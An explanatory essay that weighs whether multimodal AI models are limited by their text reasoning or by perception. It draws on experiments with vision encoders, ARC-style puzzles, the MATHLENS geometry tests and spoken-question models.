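# Is general AI capability limited by text reasoning or by multimodal integration?

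## The two claims and how they could be tested

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many models now also take in pictures, and some take in sound and video, produce images or speech, or operate a computer through its screen. Researchers call each kind of input or output a modality, and a system that handles more than one a multimodal model. People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds, need some account of how these abilities depend on one another, but they do not agree on one.

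According to the text-ceiling view, a model's ability in text limits its ability in every other modality. A company that wants a model to read charts, run a computer or direct a robot should therefore mostly improve its reasoning in text, and the other abilities will follow at modest extra cost. According to the separate-bottleneck view, seeing, hearing and acting need advances of their own, which better text reasoning does not bring. A forecaster who extends the trend in text ability to everything else is assuming the text-ceiling view, perhaps without realizing it.

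### How a multimodal model is built

The most common design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connecting layer, or projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, called the language backbone in this design, then processes the picture and the question together and writes the answer. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open model of this type, the encoder extracts visual information and the backbone reasons about it.

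The quantities involved are modest. In the default set-up of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a series of controlled training runs by researchers at Meta, the encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 16 by 16 grid and returns 256 vectors, one per square. The connecting layer may do no more than multiply each vector by a matrix of learned weights. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, used a single linear layer of this kind, on the strength of earlier work in which it had beaten more elaborate connectors. Written out, with E for the encoder, W for the matrix and B for the backbone:

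answer = B(W × E(image), question)

Because the parts are separate, engineers can replace one and keep the others. The Basque study used the same design with two versions of one language model, only one of which had instruction training in Basque. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 uses Qwen3 as its backbone because its developers expected a better language model to improve results on downstream tasks, so their choice relied in a small way on the text-ceiling view.

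A natively multimodal model learns from several modalities together from early in its training, instead of having images added to a finished language model. Some of these models have no separate encoder. One variant in the Meta runs cuts the raw pixels into patches, passes them through a light conversion step and feeds them to the main network. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network with one shared space for all modalities as the end point of the field's development, but also reports that designs with a dedicated vision encoder remain dominant among models that interpret images.

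Papers sort these designs into "early", "mid" and "late" fusion, but they apply the labels inconsistently. An and colleagues classify LLaVA, a well-known model with an attached encoder, as late fusion, but *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies it as early fusion. Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, is mid-fusion for An and colleagues and early fusion in the Meta paper. These two papers disagree about Kimi because they use different criteria. An and colleagues sort by architecture, and Kimi K2.5 has a separate encoder. The Meta researchers sort by timing, meaning whether pictures are included from the beginning of training. A model can have a separate encoder and still learn from pictures and text together throughout training, as most of the Meta models do. Timing is the more useful criterion for a dispute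 about what text training can and cannot supply.

Training on text first also seems to have consequences. The Meta group gave each model a budget of one trillion tokens and varied how many of them, from none to 800 billion, were spent on text alone before pictures were added. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the models did at general perception, at reading text and charts in images, and at spatial questions. Their text ability improved slightly, with little further gain beyond 600 billion text-only tokens. Part of the decline occurred because a later start left fewer tokens for pictures, 100 billion in the most extreme run against 500 billion in the run that mixed from the outset.

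A companion experiment removed that confound by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after the text-only phase. The models with more text-only training still made less use of the image. Their image-processing layers were less active, and they placed a smaller share of their attention on the image tokens. This is called "vision laziness" in the paper. The experiment measured internal activity, not correct answers, so the results suggest a plausible cause for the lower scores but don't prove it.

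In another arrangement, separate programs turn photographs into captions, speech into transcripts and screens into lists of buttons, and the language model works only from this text. HuggingGPT, in which a language model calls on other models as tools, is an early example. The weakness of this approach is that the descriptions can omit needed information. If a caption mentions two cups on a table but not the distance between them, the language model cannot recover that distance by reasoning. An attached encoder instead passes on 256 vectors, which may hold much of what a caption omits.

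### Who holds the two views

*Gemini will bring the next big timeline update*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives the clearest statement of the text-ceiling idea, though it accepts only half of it. The post argued that AI systems become intelligent by learning to solve a huge number of tiny problems, and that text is full of them. On this account, an image encoder such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, contributes no such problems, so attaching one to a language model and doing some fine-tuning "only adds eyes or ears or gears". The post also argued that the encoder conveys limited visual information, because it can represent only what captions commonly describe.

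But the author expected end-to-end training on several modalities to let a model extract new problem-solving circuits from images and video, and so gain visual understanding as well as visual input. On this view, text limits models with attached encoders but not natively multimodal models. A commenter who replied to the post put even more weight on text, arguing that language models can use sensory knowledge without containing it, since simple scripts can have them call outside tools, or even generate a sensory simulation with another network and interpret the result.

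The post treated Google's forthcoming Gemini as the test. Google had built Gemini to be multimodal from launch, as Fortune (2023) reported that December, and claimed numerous benchmark wins over OpenAI. Those wins could not settle the question. The two companies' models differ in size, data and much else, so a higher score does not isolate the effect of learning from pictures.

The strongest form of the text-ceiling view has two parts. The first is that the backbone does the reasoning, so a model cannot solve a visual problem that it would fail to solve from a perfect written description. The second is that reading the input correctly is a routine problem that general progress will solve. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "You have to get the language model first." He had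 worked on an OpenAI project to build an agent that would operate web pages with keyboard and mouse. He said the project came far too early, because a system that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward it could learn from. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of a language model.

That is good evidence that text ability is necessary, but not that it is enough, and Karpathy does not think it is. In the same interview he says useful agents will take about a decade, partly because current ones are "not multimodal enough". He also says they are not intelligent enough, use computers poorly and cannot keep learning. The historical record is similarly ambiguous. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) observes that progress in vision-language models has typically followed innovations in language modelling and in computer vision, so advocates and opponents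 of a text ceiling can each cite it in support.

The best-known proponent of the opposing view is Yann LeCun, who pointed to GPT-4's inability to picture how interlocking gears turn. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a more structured case in *Perception, Reason, Think, and Plan*, a survey of more than 540 publications. They argue that designs centred on language impose "critical constraints". Such models concentrate on text, images and video, and neglect touch, sensor streams and other signals that matter in physical settings. They can also produce long chains of reasoning about a fixed problem but remain poor at acting in real time as their surroundings change. Li and colleagues want reasoning to develop from perception and interaction from the start, instead of the current practice of adding senses to a finished language model.

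*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that poor alignment of modalities is one of five limits that greater scale does not remove. The paper attributes this to joint training, in which language dominates the gradients (the signals that adjust a network's weights) and the visual features adapt too little.

However, "fundamental" seems too strong a word for this mechanism. In the Meta runs, a network that shared all its weights between text and images did worse on both than networks trained on one modality alone. A network with separate feed-forward layers for each modality and shared attention layers did better on both than the single-modality networks. That result came from extremely simple data (plain coloured backgrounds and repeated letters), and with real photographs the network still did slightly worse on text than the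 text-only network. Even so, an imbalance that a change in architecture can reduce is a different kind of obstacle from an undecidable problem.

Many practical complaints about AI agents fit a mixed position. One regular user of the coding agent Claude Code argued in 2026 that the leading language models already mostly meet the bar for AGI, except that they lack real multimodality and their context windows (the amount of material a model can work with at once) are too small. A capable person would also make many mistakes if they had to help a stranger with a hard problem from a dark room, using only typed messages and the occasional screenshot, and forgot everything except a rough summary every hour. Few people would attribute those mistakes to low intelligence.

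The example supports the separate-bottleneck view of performance, but it attributes the intelligence itself to text. It also combines two handicaps, memory loss and darkness, and the memory loss might do more damage. A model can fail a visual task for reasons other than poor vision. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that Claude's struggles with a Pokémon game looked more like a limitation in using its memory system than anything else.

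### Intake, training and coverage

Much of the disagreement above comes from running together three questions.

The question of intake is whether, when a finished model is used, the information in a picture, a recording or a screen reaches the part of the system that reasons. A model makes a perception error if it misreads a 3 on a chart as an 8, even if it then computes flawlessly, and a reasoning error if it reads the 3 correctly but subtracts where it should have divided. The LessWrong reply about outside tools concerns intake because it amounts to the claim that tools can deliver what the model needs.

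The training question is whether sensory data teaches a model something that text cannot. The clearest tests can use only written questions. A researcher could train two models that differ only in whether their training data included video, then compare their answers to questions about how objects move. The hope expressed in the 2023 post for new problem-solving circuits and LeCun's example of the gears both concern this question.

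Coverage is the question of whether a task needs senses or limbs at all. A strong reasoner without arms cannot load a dishwasher, but that failure is not evidence about its reasoning or its ability to interpret a photograph of the dishwasher. When Li and colleagues complain about missing touch and sensor data, they are mostly raising a coverage problem. The answer depends on which tasks a person counts as "general", so two forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology can still disagree on it.

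Any combination of answers is possible. Training on images might not improve a model's reasoning, even if the model gets half of its chart questions wrong because it misreads the charts. Or training on video might greatly improve a model's physical intuition, even if its users only type to it. The claim that "multimodality is the bottleneck" is therefore testable only when it specifies intake, training or coverage.

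### A formula for intake

Intake has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance that a model reads the input correctly, and r the chance that it reasons correctly once it has done so. If a misread input always leads to a wrong answer, then:

success = p × r

If a model reads correctly 60% of the time and reasons correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases. Perfect reasoning would raise that to 60%, and perfect reading would raise it to 90%. At these rates, one extra percentage point of reading accuracy adds 0.9 points to the score, while one extra point of reasoning accuracy adds 0.6. If the two rates were swapped, improving reasoning would help more. Mohsin and colleagues use a similar product for another multi-stage system, a model that looks up documents. Its success rate can't exceed the chance that the search finds the right document times the chance that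 the model attends to it.

Taken literally, the text-ceiling view is trivially true under this formula. The product can never exceed r or p, so reasoning and reading are both always ceilings. The view becomes a substantive claim only with the added assumption that p is already close to 100%, or that it rises along with r without special effort. The separate-bottleneck view requires p to stay well below 100% while r improves.

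People often reason as if one of two other rules held instead of the product. Under a minimum rule, the weaker skill alone determines the score. Under a sum, here an equally weighted average, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other.

| Rule | Score at 60% reading, 90% reasoning | With perfect reasoning | With perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 54% | 60% | 90% |
| Minimum | 60% | 60% | 90% |
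| Equal-weight sum | 75% | 80% | 95% |

The minimum rule is the literal meaning of "bottleneck". Under it, improving reasoning doesn't raise the score until reading catches up. Under the product rule, it still raises the score, but by less. The sum rule is a poor fit for a single question, since a model that could read nothing would still score 45%. It does fit an index that averages separate tests, which is one way a headline figure for "general" ability can hide the fact that a model barely sees.

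Coverage also matters, because the overall score is a weighted sum over different kinds of task. Suppose that a share t of the tasks needs only text, and that the rest need the same model to read images too. With the numbers above, perfect reasoning would raise the overall score to t + 0.6 × (1 − t), while perfect reading would raise it to 90% whatever t is. The two are equal at t = 75%. If more than three quarters of the tasks are pure text, better reasoning can raise the score more, even for a model that misreads four pictures in ten. Two people could therefore accept the same measurements of intake and recommend opposite research programmes if they assume different values of t. For tasks that end in a movement, the score must also be multiplied by the success rate at carrying out the action, which is zero for a system that cannot act.

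To estimate p, an experimenter can give a model the same problems as text and as pictures. If it solves 90% of the written versions and 54% of the pictured ones, the implied rate of correct reading is 54 / 90 = 60%. This estimate could be too low, because the written versions may be easier if their writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Guessing makes the estimate too high. With four answer options, a model that guesses after each misreading gains another 0.4 × 25% = 10 points on the pictured versions, which raises the implied reading rate to 64 / 90 ≈ 71%. Models can also do better than chance by answering mostly from the wording of the question, which distorts the estimate further.

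A harder problem is that p and r may not change independently. The Meta researchers held picture data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose in all four of their categories of visual question, with the largest gains on questions that draw on knowledge and on reading text and charts. Better reasoning or wider knowledge could explain the gain on knowledge questions. The gain in chart reading is more interesting because it may mean that text also helps a model to read images, as a strong text-ceiling view requires, but final scores alone cannot settle that. In the experiments on timing, however, training on text before pictures, instead of alongside them, appears to weaken the model's use of the image. The effect of more text on p may therefore depend on the training schedule, and a correlation between text and vision scores across finished models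 would not show whether the text had strengthened or weakened p.

### What each view predicts

The predictions below assume the strong form of each view given above. Real results will often fall between the columns, where the size of the effect is what matters. The last row accounts for a third factor that can produce the results either view predicts.

| Observation | Expected if text sets the ceiling | Expected if other modalities are a separate bottleneck |
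|---|---|---|
| The same problems as text and as pictures | Similar scores, and a gap that closes as text reasoning improves | A lasting gap, made up mostly of perception errors |
| An accurate written description replaces the picture | Little change | A large gain |
| A stronger language backbone with the same vision encoder | Gains on nearly all visual tasks | Gains where reasoning is hard, few where the detail is fine |
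| Images or video added to the training data | No new abilities in reasoning | Abilities that extra text does not produce |
| Text and vision scores across many models | They rise together | Models with equal text scores differ widely in vision |
| Computer use and robotics after a jump in text ability | Rapid improvement with little new data | Slow improvement until developers collect data on actions |
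| Better memory or a better harness (the software around the model), with the same model | No large change | No large change; a big gain would count against both explanations |

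## The same problem given as text, as a picture and as speech

Giving a model the same problem in several forms is the most direct way to estimate how often it reads its input correctly. On the whole, the results support the separate-bottleneck view, because models usually do worse with the picture, sometimes much worse. But part of this drop in performance occurs on problems where the model can identify the relevant facts and do the reasoning, which neither view predicts.

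### Puzzles with and without written descriptions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow cell in a small corner block determines how far a green shape rotates. People find most of the puzzles easy. The puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, so AI companies have cited ARC scores as evidence of general reasoning ability.

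In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that such scores depend largely on vision. They used three sets of ARC-style puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees line drawings that share a concept and others that lack it, and must sort a new drawing into one of the two groups. In ACRE, the solver sees six scenes with objects and a board that may light up, and must predict what the board will do in new scenes.

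In the ordinary condition, the model receives all the images and answers. In the two-stage condition, a model first describes each image, prompted to focus on things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. A model then solves the puzzle using the descriptions. The describing model never sees two images together, so it cannot work out the rule and include it in the text. Under the paper's formal definition, the solving model also receives the images, so this test is less strict than one in which the second step uses only the descriptions.

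In the table, the same model does both jobs. The last two columns come from a manual reading of the models' written reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC tasks, 50 ACRE tasks and 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks.

| Puzzles and model | Score, images only | Score with descriptions | Misreadings among failures, images only | Misreadings among failures, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
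| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

The gains are similar in percentage points, but the starting scores and the scores expected from guessing differ. GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC rises two and a half times, from a very low base. Bongard-LOGO has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50%, and 62% is not far above that. ACRE has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33% if each query counts separately, and LLaVA-1.5 with its own descriptions is still at that level.

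In the most informative test, Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a fairly weak open model, descriptions of ACRE images written by the much stronger GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% with these descriptions, compared with 34.5% with its own. Working directly from the images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% and GPT-4o scored 93%. Replacing LLaVA's descriptions with GPT-4o's therefore closed 48 points of the 71-point gap between the models. LLaVA-1.5 can evidently reason fairly well about scenes it cannot make out, provided it is given good descriptions of them.

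Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception errors. Adding misread examples and misread test images across the three image-only conditions gives 103 of 120 failures, or 86%. Perfect reading would probably fix a smaller share. The annotators assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misreading hides any reasoning error that would have followed it. Descriptions reduced misreadings from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34 as hidden ones surfaced. Removing 41 misreadings therefore led to a net gain of only 24 solved puzzles.

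Mini-ARC shows this most clearly. With images alone, GPT-4o read 11 of the 50 sampled puzzles without a detected mistake and solved 6 of them. With descriptions, it read 26 without a detected mistake and solved 13. In terms of the product formula, its reading rate rose from 22% to 52%, while its reasoning rate stayed at roughly half. Perfect reading would therefore get GPT-4o to about 50% on these puzzles, which is well above 8% but far from a solution. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the paper's title is a little too strong, because Mini-ARC does test reasoning, even though a model with poor vision rarely gets that far.

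### What a description adds besides accuracy

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain in the same-model comparison to better perception, arguing that descriptions of single images cannot make the rule easier to find. This seems wrong, because a description includes some features and omits others, and choosing those features is part of solving an abstract puzzle. The same drawing might be described as "a closed shape with a notch", "six line segments" or "an arrow pointing left". If the hidden concept is about notches, a model that happens to write the first description has already picked out the relevant feature before it sees another drawing. This can happen even when each image is described separately so that the model cannot compare them. The prompt also makes the rule easier to find, because it directs the model to the kinds of features that designers of such puzzles use in their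 rules.

The extra step may also help, regardless of what the words contain. *Compose and Fuse*, a study of how models combine facts from several modalities, found that models struggle to recognize facts and reason about them in a single pass. A simple two-step prompt, which told the model to recognize the facts first and then reason about them, restored performance. *Compose and Fuse* concludes that integration, not perception, is the main barrier. The prompt closely resembles the same-model condition in the puzzle experiments, so two groups observed much the same effect but drew opposite conclusions.

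Swapping the descriptions on ACRE partly settles this. LLaVA-1.5 works in two steps whether it uses its own descriptions or GPT-4o's, so the extra step cannot explain the 48-point difference between them. The extra step could explain all of the 12.5 points that LLaVA gained from its own descriptions, and GPT-4o's similar gains on the other two sets. The evidence for a perception bottleneck is therefore strong for a weak model on ACRE and ambiguous elsewhere.

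Even the 48 points may include some help with reasoning, because a stronger model may write descriptions that are better organized as well as more accurate. The reverse swap, giving GPT-4o only LLaVA's descriptions, would help to resolve this, but Wang and colleagues did not run it. If GPT-4o did poorly, accurate reading would clearly be the limiting factor. If it did well, that would suggest that a good reasoner can work around bad descriptions, which would support the text-ceiling view.

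Each ARC grid can also be written as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour, which a model can take as text without losing any information. Wang and colleagues print one puzzle in both forms and observe that people find it far harder as rows of digits. They do not compare models' scores on the two forms, so the example is only about people. It does show that a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning if the form of the puzzle does not suit the solver. Similarly, a high score on number grids is no evidence that a model can interpret images.

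The number grids are not a neutral test of reasoning either, because the solver has to reconstruct shapes that are obvious in the picture. In a list written row by row, two cells that touch vertically are several numbers apart. Some of the solvers that Wang and colleagues survey avoid this problem by not using language. One group treated ARC as a task of turning one image into another, used standard vision architectures and reported large gains.

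Researchers also draw the line between perception and reasoning in different places. Wang and colleagues define perception as recognizing objects. *Lost in Perception* (2026), which covers physics and geometry, extends it to identifying the concepts or principles that a diagram depicts, and uses "reasoning" only for the derivation. If a model fails to notice that a drawing shows a balanced lever, that is a perception error under the second definition but arguably a reasoning error under the first.

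*ThinkWise* (2026), which trains a model to judge when an image calls for long deliberation, treats reasoning that drifts away from the image as a separate category of failure. The method reduced the share of failures due to misreading by 8.4 points and the share due to drift by 6.1, while the shares due to reasoning and calculation rose by 5.9 and 8.5. Those two shares rose because shares of the remaining failures must add up to 100%, not because the models had become worse at reasoning. Percentages of "perception errors" from different papers are comparable only if the categories match.

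### Geometry problems with the facts under control

Geometry avoids some of these problems because an experimenter can list every fact that a solution needs. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a test called MATHLENS from a database that stores each problem as a set of formal statements, for example that angle ABC is 50° or that three points lie on one line. One program turned each statement into a plain sentence, and another drew a new diagram that satisfied all the statements. The text and diagram versions used the same question, which left out any fact that the description or diagram supplied.

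This avoids relying on a human or model writer, who might explain too much or too little. An earlier test, MathVerse, had written versions that left some facts to the diagram, so a model could have failed on the text because it lacked information. The database's formal solutions confirm that MATHLENS descriptions contain enough to derive the answer. The text may still be somewhat easier, since it lists the relevant facts. Two of the researchers screened the candidate problems by hand and kept 56%. The final set has 926 problems, and the human annotators solved all of them.

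Each problem also comes with about seven short questions about single facts in the diagram, such as which of two angles measures 50°. A model can fail a diagram problem in four ways. It may get the short questions wrong but solve the written version, which counts as a perception error. It may get the short questions right but fail the written version, which counts as a reasoning error. It may fail both. Or it may pass both and still fail to solve the problem from the diagram, which Chung and colleagues call an integration error.

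The table shows accuracy on the written problems and on the newly drawn diagrams. OVR-7B and Revisual-R1 both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. Their developers trained them first on written reasoning alone and then with images, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers. The last column is the diagram score divided by the text score.

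| Model | Text | Diagram | Difference in points | Diagram score as share of text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% | 5.7 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9% | 41.0% | 11.9 | 78% |
| OVR-7B, after text training | 66.2% | 38.7% | 27.5 | 58% |
| OVR-7B, after image training too | 70.4% | 43.7% | 26.7 | 62% |
| Revisual-R1, after text training | 62.3% | 39.2% | 23.1 | 63% |
| Revisual-R1, after image training too | 63.8% | 45.8% | 18.0 | 72% |
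| GLM-4.1V-9B, base | 40.0% | 44.7% | −4.7 | 112% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, thinking | 69.2% | 59.9% | 9.3 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.1% | 10.0 | 80% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 13.1 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 79.9% | 69.2% | 10.7 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 82.3% | 72.7% | 9.6 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 75.1% | 61.2% | 13.9 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 84.1% | 64.4% | 19.7 | 77% |

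Every model in the table except the GLM base model does better with text. For these models, poor reasoning can explain only some of the failures on diagrams. OpenAI's o3 fails 38.6% of the diagram problems but only 25.5% of the written ones, so problems that it solves as text must account for at least 13.1 percentage points of its diagram failures, or about a third of them. For Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, the same calculation gives at least 55%. The true shares could be higher, because a model may also fail a problem as text and solve it as a diagram. These figures combine perception and integration errors, which total scores cannot separate.

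To separate them, Chung and colleagues compared results problem by problem. Training with images mainly reduced the cases in which a model failed both the short questions and the written problem. But many of those cases moved into the integration category instead of becoming correct answers, and that category made up a growing share of the remaining failures as the others shrank.

Comparing the two OpenAI models suggests that this remainder might be large. GPT-4o's accuracy on the short questions ranges from 60% to 95%, depending on the type of fact. It scores 60% on whether points form a quadrilateral, where guessing would get 50%. o3's accuracy ranges from 93% to 100%. Yet when the models work from diagrams, GPT-4o keeps 80% of its text score and o3 keeps only slightly more, 82%. If misreading single facts were the main reason for the gap between text and diagrams, o3 should have nearly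 closed it. The comparison is imperfect, since o3 solves harder problems when they are given as text, and those may have more complicated diagrams.

Neither view of the bottleneck explains this well. On the text-ceiling view, a model that can read the facts and do the reasoning should succeed, while on the separate-bottleneck view, most failures should be misreadings. The product formula doesn't explain it any better, because it assumes that once a model has read a picture correctly, it reasons as well from the picture as from words. The formula would need a third factor, the chance that the model uses the right facts in its reasoning.

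Chung and colleagues describe integration as a residual that may still contain undetected perception errors. Each short question has only two options, so a model can pass some by luck. The questions also tell the model what to look for. A proofreader asked whether a particular word is misspelled will usually answer correctly, but may miss the same mistake in a full page. Similarly, a model might confirm that an angle measures 50° when asked, but not notice the angle when nobody mentions it.

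Some evidence for this explanation comes from Chung and colleagues, who altered the diagrams without changing the answers. o3 scored 61.4% on the original diagrams and 62.9% on rotated ones, but 49.9% on diagrams with one to three irrelevant triangles or quadrilaterals added. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking fell from 64.4% to 51.0% when the diagrams contained a few extra lines. The altered diagrams still contained all the necessary facts, but the models had more material to sort through. This could be called poor perception or poor selection of evidence, but either way, describing each separate fact better would not necessarily fix it.

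*Math Blind*, another diagnostic study of diagrams, reports that multimodal models do poorly even on basic tasks such as classifying shapes and counting objects. The weaker models in MATHLENS have similar trouble. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, is at or near chance on questions about parallel lines, equal angles and quadrilaterals. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do not show this weakness, at least on the facts that MATHLENS covers. Basic misreading therefore looks more like a property of particular models than a permanent feature of the technology.

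Geometry diagrams are a narrow and unusually symbolic kind of picture. Chung and colleagues also collected 107 problems of other kinds, including charts, photographs and spatial puzzles, and found that training again mainly affected perception, though the effects were less stable. They could not control the content of these problems as tightly. The frontier models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

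### Does the visual penalty grow as language models improve?

Goyal (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*, proposed that the gap between text and pictures will widen. The paper contains no experiments, but it defines measures that existing data can fill in. They compare a model's scores on one task under three conditions:

- F: the model receives the picture and a written question, as usual.
- T: a text version with all the relevant facts replaces the picture.
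- V: the model receives the picture with the question drawn into it as an image, and no text at all.

Goyal uses these to define the Toll of Seeing (T − F), the Curse of Seeing (T − V) and the Fallacy of Seeing (F − V). In one of the paper's invented examples, a model correctly predicts a share price's movement 95% of the time from a table and 60% of the time from a chart of the same prices, so the toll is 35 points. For an ideal model, all three would be zero. That standard measures consistency, not ability, since a model that failed everything in all three conditions would also meet it.

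The paper uses the Fallacy of Seeing, a difference between two scores, to locate the fault. It takes a positive value as a sign that the vision encoder is at fault, because the model has trouble reading words drawn as an image. It takes a negative value as a sign that the connecting layer is at fault, because the model does better when everything arrives through one channel. The difference may not be enough to locate the fault, since a negative value could also arise because a question printed beside the relevant part of a picture helps the model find that part. In MATHLENS, models learned more readily from labels placed next to the element they describe than from marks placed at a distance.

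Goyal calls the prediction of a widening gap the Divergence Law of Multimodal Scaling. Goyal argues that all visual information has to pass through a narrow connecting layer. As the language backbone grows, its reasoning improves faster than the layer's capacity, so T rises faster than F. A larger backbone also gets better at guessing answers from the wording of the question. This can raise F even if the model uses the picture no better, so anyone who looks only at the usual benchmark can miss the problem.

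Part of this prediction is true for a less interesting reason, which is that the toll grows as reasoning improves even if vision stays the same. Suppose a model always reads 80% of pictures correctly. If its reasoning succeeds 40% of the time, the toll is 40% × 20% = 8 points. If its reasoning improves to 90%, the toll rises to 18 points. In general, the toll is r × (1 − p), where r is the success rate of reasoning and p that of reading, so it grows with r unless p improves fast enough to compensate. A larger toll in points is therefore weak evidence that vision is falling behind. The ratio F / T is a better measure because it equals p in this simple model.

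MATHLENS reports F and T but not V. The comparison closest to Goyal's conjecture is between the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The larger model has a toll of 11.9 points, compared with 5.7 for the smaller one, and keeps 78% of its text score, compared with 85%. Both differences are in the predicted direction. Two sizes are too few to establish a law, but sampling error would not easily produce a change in toll this large, since the standard error on a score near 50% is about 1.6 points with 926 problems.

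Training on text alone raised text scores much more than diagram scores. OVR-7B gained 27.3 points on text and 5.5 on diagrams over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Revisual-R1 gained 23.4 and 6.0. The diagram gains were about a fifth and a quarter the size of the text gains, respectively. This counts against the expectation that visual ability will follow text ability with modest extra effort. Some of the improvement did transfer, since diagram scores rose even though the training used no images.

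The text training even improved answers to some of the short questions about diagrams. Revisual-R1's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 82.3% at reading the value of an angle, and from 52.3% to 64.0% on quadrilaterals. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons better can reconsider an ambiguous first impression. In one of their examples, the text-trained model identified which of two named angles measured 25° partly by reasoning that one of them would require a line that did not appear to be in the diagram. Such reasoning compensates for weak vision but does not replace vision, and accuracy on questions about lengths showed no similar gain.

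Other models in the table do not fit the conjecture. From GPT-4o to o3, the text score rose by 25.4 points and the diagram score by 22.3, nearly nine-tenths as much. Turning on thinking slightly reduced the drop in score from text to diagrams in Gemini 2.5 Flash but increased it in Claude Sonnet 4. GLM-4.1V-9B with thinking and OVR-7B after image training score about the same on text, 69.2% and 70.4%, yet GLM is 16 points ahead on diagrams. Chung and colleagues compared released models that differ in data and many other details, so these comparisons cannot show what caused the differences.

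The results support a weaker version of Goyal's conjecture. The visual penalty grows when developers improve written reasoning and do little else, but it can hold steady or shrink when they also train with images. Revisual-R1's penalty, for example, fell from 23.1 to 18.0 points in its second phase of training. Because ordinary additional training can reduce the penalty, it does not look like a structural limit of models with attached encoders, though improving the language model alone does not remove it.

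### Spoken questions

Speech should be the easiest case to interpret because a transcript of a spoken logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while a written description of a photograph always leaves something out. If a model does worse when it hears the question than when it reads it, facts missing from the transcript cannot be the reason.

To handle spoken questions, a developer can build either a transcribe-then-reason pipeline, in which the language model works only from a transcript, or a native speech model, in which an audio encoder passes vectors to the backbone. Comparing both with the written question splits the penalty in two:

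penalty for speech = (written score − pipeline score) + (pipeline score − native score)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to mishearing, and the second is the accuracy lost, or possibly gained, by reasoning directly from sound. If a system scored 90% on written questions, 88% through a pipeline and 70% natively, mishearing would account for only 2 of the 20 points lost, provided all three tests used the same backbone. The remaining 18 would resemble the integration errors in MATHLENS. A text-ceiling advocate could reasonably cite this case as support, because a developer could remove most of the loss by converting speech to text.

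The pipeline works less well when the answer depends on something other than the words, because an ordinary transcript leaves out tone, emotion and background noise. A test made only of logic questions would not detect this weakness, so it would make the pipeline look better than it is for general use.

*Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) examines a related problem in a model of about 10 billion parameters built for Southeast Asian languages. The model connects audio and vision encoders to a language backbone. Its audio encoder produces one vector for every 300 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second question becomes about 33 vectors. The team trained the model first to perceive and then to reason, first on 423,000 written examples and then on about 21,000 that included images, sound or video.

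The added reasoning improved performance in mathematics by 11.2% and helped the model interpret audio clips shorter than ten seconds. With clips longer than thirty seconds, however, long chains of reasoning gradually lost their connection to the timing of the sound, which the team calls "temporal drift". Accuracy also fell from 91.06% to 78.98% on multiple-choice questions about regional images, and from 87.48% to 81.61% on questions about videos. The model made more mistakes when it transcribed text from images, even after the team ignored the extra words that a model that writes longer answers tends to add.

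These results conflict with those from the short questions in MATHLENS, where training on written reasoning improved the reading of several kinds of fact. Geometry may be a favourable case, since a model can check a doubtful reading against rules about angles and lines. A model has no comparable rules for deciding which dish is in a photograph or when a sound occurred, and if it reasons at length about such things it may abandon a correct first reading. Whether reasoning raises or lowers the reading rate seems to depend on how much the rest of the problem constrains the answer.

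The MERaLiON Team compared versions of one model before and after reasoning training. It did not compare written questions with the same questions read aloud, so its results give neither bracketed quantity in the formula above and cannot show whether the penalty for speech is narrowing. They do show that a native model can get better at mathematics while getting worse at following a long recording. A rising score on short spoken logic questions would therefore not establish that a model listens well.

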